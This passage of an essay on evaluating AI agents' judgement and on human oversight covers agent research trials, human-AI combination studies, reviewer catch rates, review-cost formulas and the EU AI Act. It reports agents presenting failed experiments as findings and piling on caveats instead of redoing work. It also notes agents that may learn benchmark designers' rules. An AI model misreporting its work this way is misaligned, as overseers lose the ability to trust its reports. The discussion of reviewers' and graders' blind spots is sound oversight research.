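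Current simulations don't test how an agent frames a problem, as the sceptics say, but framing can be partly measured. The shop's directors asked about their host after an outage that a configuration change had caused. An agent that studied the incident file might reply that a new host would not have prevented the outage, and that the shop should check changes before releasing them. An evaluator could collect many cases where someone asked the wrong question and investigators later established the real cause, then count how often agents and people notice the mistake. This test would still miss the framings that matter most to Sako and Felin, the ones nobody had thought of when the evaluator wrote the answer key.

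### What evidence would move each side

As a test of his position, Felin imagines a language model trained on the science of 1633 and predicts that it would reject Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. Researchers in Zurich have since built Ranke-4B, a set of models trained only on texts from before cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. Felin says that these models repeat the dominant beliefs of their time and cannot reason about new problems. If the theories or businesses proposed by a larger model of this kind later succeeded more often than chance would explain, that should count against his position. Evaluators would have to set the scoring rules beforehand, since a model that produces thousands of ideas will get some right by luck. They would also need a human baseline, because many educated people in 1633 would have rejected Galileo's claim too.

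Asking agents to choose ventures whose results are still unknown could be just as informative. Felin cites a 2025 study by Bonelli, in which investors who adopted data-driven tools became better at picking companies that resembled past successes but less likely to back the unusual ones that became major successes. If the agents picked more of these rare successes than experienced investors did, the claim that AI only looks backwards would be much harder to defend. Ranking ventures well on average would not be enough, because Felin already accepts that models can predict what usually happens.

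The most damaging result for Csaszar and Lakhani would be agents that master benchmarks without getting better at anything else. If companies trained agents until they beat every rule and every MBA class in these simulations, but the agents showed no improvement in new simulations or in predictions about real companies, that would suggest they had learned the designers' rules. Failure in one new market would be less informative, because a simulation can be badly designed. Csaszar's first proposition, that people working with AI will outperform people alone on strategic tasks "with verifiable outcomes", is easier to confirm, but confirming it would not answer the sceptics' main objection, which concerns tasks without such outcomes.

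Lakhani's tournaments could test the two positions if the teams had to choose which problem to solve as well as how to solve it. One team might find the shop a cheaper host, and another might show the directors that they should change how they release software. If both plans worked, profit alone might not show which team had found the more important problem, and the organisers would have to ask a panel of experts.

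## Where human judgement is still needed, and how well it works

Lakhani's tournament would need a panel because no program could pick the winner. A missing program is only one of four reasons to keep people involved in agents' work, and better agents would weaken some of these reasons more than others:

- No check exists, so an expert's opinion is the only available grade.
- A check exists, but someone has to find out whether it works.
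- Someone has to decide what the work should achieve.
- Someone has to answer for the result.

Discussions of "human oversight" often fail to distinguish judging the quality of work from setting goals and taking responsibility for the result, although these roles call for different people. A scientist who can grade a research paper has no special authority to set a company's goals, and a director who is responsible for a product may be unable to judge its code.

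### Research questions without an answer key

No program can grade an answer to an open research question, so in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) relied on human reviewers. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and researchers who had written those papers reviewed what the agents wrote. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new tables of data differ from what a model expects.

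Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, \$3,000 of model calls, computing time for experiments and access to the web. The agents handled all the engineering except for one bug in the harness, which the researchers fixed. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired machines that kept crashing. The reviewers noticed that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

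The two agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small or hand-picked data, then presented the failures as findings. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both spent less than half their budget for model calls.

The agents also had automated reviewers. One, a second agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. But it listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redoing the work. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether this reviewer recognises quality, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

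Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or harness is less likely to explain them. Ordinary peer review would not clearly have been a better test, because when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

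Newer agents may well show better research judgement, but people would still have to judge which papers are good. That need shrinks only when an automated reviewer has proved accurate on a mix of good and bad papers.

### Checks that need checking

Statistical analysis is easier to check than a new research idea, because methodologists agree that many practices are mistakes. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with two different personas analysed four datasets and produced different results. An AI reviewer checked for major methodological errors and passed 137 of 160 analyses. Its pass rate barely changed over three runs, but that doesn't show its judgements were correct.

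The researchers had people with PhD-level statistical training review 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and did not tell them that agents had done the work. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40. The human reviewers agreed only weakly with one another (0.30 on AC1, a chance-corrected measure like kappa), so their majority verdict is an unreliable standard for judging the AI reviewer.

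Neither kind of review would stop a researcher from steering an agent towards a convenient result using only defensible methods, because each analysis would pass by itself. Someone has to recognise that checking each analysis for major errors is too narrow, and ask how many other analyses the agent could have reported.

As automated graders improve, people can check a smaller random sample of the graders' verdicts. They should still check some, because a grader and an agent built on similar models may make the same mistakes. Changing the agent, the grader or the kind of work can also make an old audit useless.

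### Setting the goal and answering for the result

OpenAI's staff have handed much of the work to AI agents while still choosing the goals. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that the company reached its target of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

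Even well-defined tasks often needed a person. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some interventions probably rescued a stuck agent, while others may have happened because the researcher saw an early result and wanted something different. The figure doesn't separate the two, and better agents would reduce only the rescues.

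An automated classifier produced this figure, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed many of the hardest tasks to check. The figure also doesn't measure how often agents would have failed without help.

An agent could learn to predict what a laboratory's leaders would choose and might then need to ask them less often, but its predictions would matter only because they were about what the leaders wanted. When leaders disagree, as the online shop's directors do about the value of a dependable site, a more capable agent can explain the disagreement but has no authority to settle it.

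The need for human accountability also has little to do with how capable AI is. In *Should GenAI Do Strategy?*, Olenick attributes to Csaszar the view that goal-setting and accountability are the two things nobody can outsource to AI, because an executive can go bankrupt or be imprisoned and an AI system can't. Olenick founded a company that sells AI for strategy, so he stands to gain if everything between those two stages is automated.

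If a company uses an agent to rank job applicants, a rejected applicant can ask the company for an explanation, and a perfect record on earlier applicants would not excuse it from giving one. But people can be accountable for results without reviewing each one, as an online shop's directors are for refunds they never see. Accountability is therefore a stronger reason to give a named person the authority to change or stop the system than to have that person approve each ranking.

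### When people and AI work together

Whether human involvement improves the work, on average, depends on what the combined work is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output.

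Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the better of the two would beat the combination about 56% of the time.

Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19. The gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and might be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

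Relative skill mattered more. Where people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI system was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Two tasks from one experiment, which used the same design for both, show how this can happen:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

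The combined score depends on whom people trust when they and the AI system disagree. Suppose the two make mistakes independently, and people keep any answer on which both agree. On the hotel reviews, exactly one of them would then be right in about 48% of cases. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have picked the right answer in about 60% of those cases, but they would have been right in 69% of them if they had always trusted the AI system. On the birds, the same calculation implies that people picked the right answer in 86% of such cases, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

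Comparing combinations with the better performer is a little unfair to them, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be partly due to luck. If people and the AI system were equally good, and each average had a standard error of 0.15 standard deviations, the higher average would look about 0.08 better than it really was. This could explain part of the average loss of 0.23, but hardly the loss of 0.54 where the AI system was better.

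Most of those systems predate today's generative models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of which were not in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (by an effect size of 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments didn't measure the AI system alone.

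The newer evidence is more encouraging about dividing a task between people and AI. Combinations that did this performed better on both comparisons. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had tried it. The newer finding is exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways.

AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for *AutoAnalysis*, so its results also need checking. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 30 papers at each stage, and an agent from a different model family checked larger samples. Even if the researchers found no errors in 30 papers, the true error rate could be nearly 10%. They call their review a sanity check and ask for larger, independent audits.

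*Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) studied strategy by randomly assigning 976 managers to develop a business theory alone, with GPT-4o, or with Aristotle, a system of three specialised agents. Managers with either kind of AI became more confident. Expert ratings of their work rose modestly with GPT-4o but did not rise on average with Aristotle. With Aristotle, experienced managers improved without becoming overconfident, while highly educated ones became more confident without doing better. These subgroup results are less dependable than the averages, and the study did not test AI working alone. The managers' confidence was a poor guide to whether the AI had improved their work.

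### Reviewers who accept wrong output

A reviewer is most useful when the AI system is wrong, but that is also when its advice is most misleading. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model got right. On the 76 it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. When people saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

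Experts don't always act on the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of a model judge for teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the errors planted in the judge's output and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct verdicts. At these rates, if 5% of a judge's verdicts were wrong, only about one in five expert objections would concern a real error. The experts then revised 21% of their own ratings where the judge was wrong, only slightly more than the 17% where it was right.

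Reviewers check less when they expect fewer errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) told one group of reviewers that 3% of drafts contained a wrong figure, when the true rate was 30%. They looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures reached the client in 9 briefs. Reviewers who knew the true rate always looked something up and let no wrong figures through. Across these two groups and a third, reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it, so the failures came from not looking. The reviewers were apparently language models following a prompt. People may behave differently, though they also have a reason to check less when they expect to find nothing.

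A reviewer also needs to see the right evidence. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only its visible output. The agent did not fully complete any task. Many different faults in the code can produce the same symptom, so the reviewers could see that something was wrong but not where.

Human review can work well under better conditions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking requests for a court to rule against a party that has not responded to a lawsuit. People working without the AI assistant did worse than it did on every legal requirement. People working with it caught most of its mistakes and did better than the assistant alone on most requirements. They accepted some of its bad recommendations but gained more from the good ones. This differs from the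 average result, which is that people lower the performance of an AI system that is better than they are at the task. Checking one legal requirement at a time may have helped by giving reviewers something specific to look for.

### When a review is worth its cost

A company can use these catch rates to decide which work to review. Let $p$ be the chance that a piece of work contains an error, $L$ the loss if nobody corrects it, $d$ the chance that the reviewer catches it, and $c$ the cost of the review. Review is worthwhile when

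$$p \times L \times d > c$$

Suppose an agent drafts supplier contracts. If 5% contain an error that costs \$2,000, and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, each review prevents an expected loss of \$60. At \$25 a review, the company gains \$35 per contract. If the agent improves and only 0.5% of contracts contain an error, each review prevents an expected loss of \$6 and costs more than it saves. Review breaks even at an error rate of about 2.1%.

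If an agent's error rate is normally 0.5%, checking a random sample of contracts is enough to detect a rise. The sample has to be larger than it would be with a perfect reviewer, because the reviewer misses 40% of errors. If the reviewer finds no errors in about 240 contracts, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2.1%. Even if the rate is still 0.5%, the reviewer would find at least one error in a sample that size about half the time, so a single error is a reason to check more contracts but not yet to review them all.

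The catch rate can change with the error rate. In *Counting the Bandages*, 12 of 40 drafts were expected to contain a wrong figure, and the over-trusting reviewers caught only 3 of those 12, or 25%. At that rate, reviewing contracts with a 5% error rate would prevent exactly \$25 of losses, leaving the company no net gain. A company can measure the catch rate instead of assuming it by planting a few known errors, as *EduPanel* did.

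Reviewers can also spoil good work, as analysts did in the phishing trial when they rejected correct warnings. If a reviewer wrongly changes a share $h$ of correct work, at a cost of $M$ each time, the condition becomes

$$p \times L \times d - (1-p) \times h \times M > c$$

If the error rate is 5% and a reviewer spoils 4% of the correct contracts, at a loss of $1,000 each, the expected loss is $38 per contract reviewed. That leaves $22 of the $60, which no longer covers the cost of the review.

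For work with many steps, the company also has to decide when to check. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a person confirms the work only at the end, one early error can force a complete restart, whereas confirming every step is tedious. An early error does more damage because later steps depend on it, so an early check can be worthwhile even when the same check near the end would not be.

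The rule needs a measured error rate, which strategic work usually lacks. The shop's directors can't count how many of an agent's last 200 recommendations about hosts were wrong. They could instead work out how likely a bad choice must be to justify a review. If a bad choice would cost £50,000, and a consultant charging £2,000 would catch half of such choices, the review is worth paying for when the chance of a bad choice exceeds 8%. The directors might agree that the chance is higher than that, but they would be guessing. The figure of half is also a guess, because nobody has counted how many bad choices the consultant catches and misses.

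### What European law requires of overseers

Whether the EU's AI Act requires human oversight depends on where a company uses an AI system. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall under these rules, but one that looks for the cause of the shop's outage probably would not, even if its work is hard to check.

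The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
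- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. It allows exceptions, for instance in policing and border control. If each person misses 40% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss the same false match only 16% of the time. If they trust the system for the same reasons, that figure will be higher.

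Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set a share of errors that human overseers must catch, or require a person to review every output. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

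None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI systems in products already covered by EU safety rules listed in Annex I.

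Regulators will have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance, and that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that a hiring system has a stop button and that its overseer attended a course. To learn whether the overseer notices when the system rejects a qualified applicant, the inspector would have to plant some wrongful rejections and count how many the overseer reverses.
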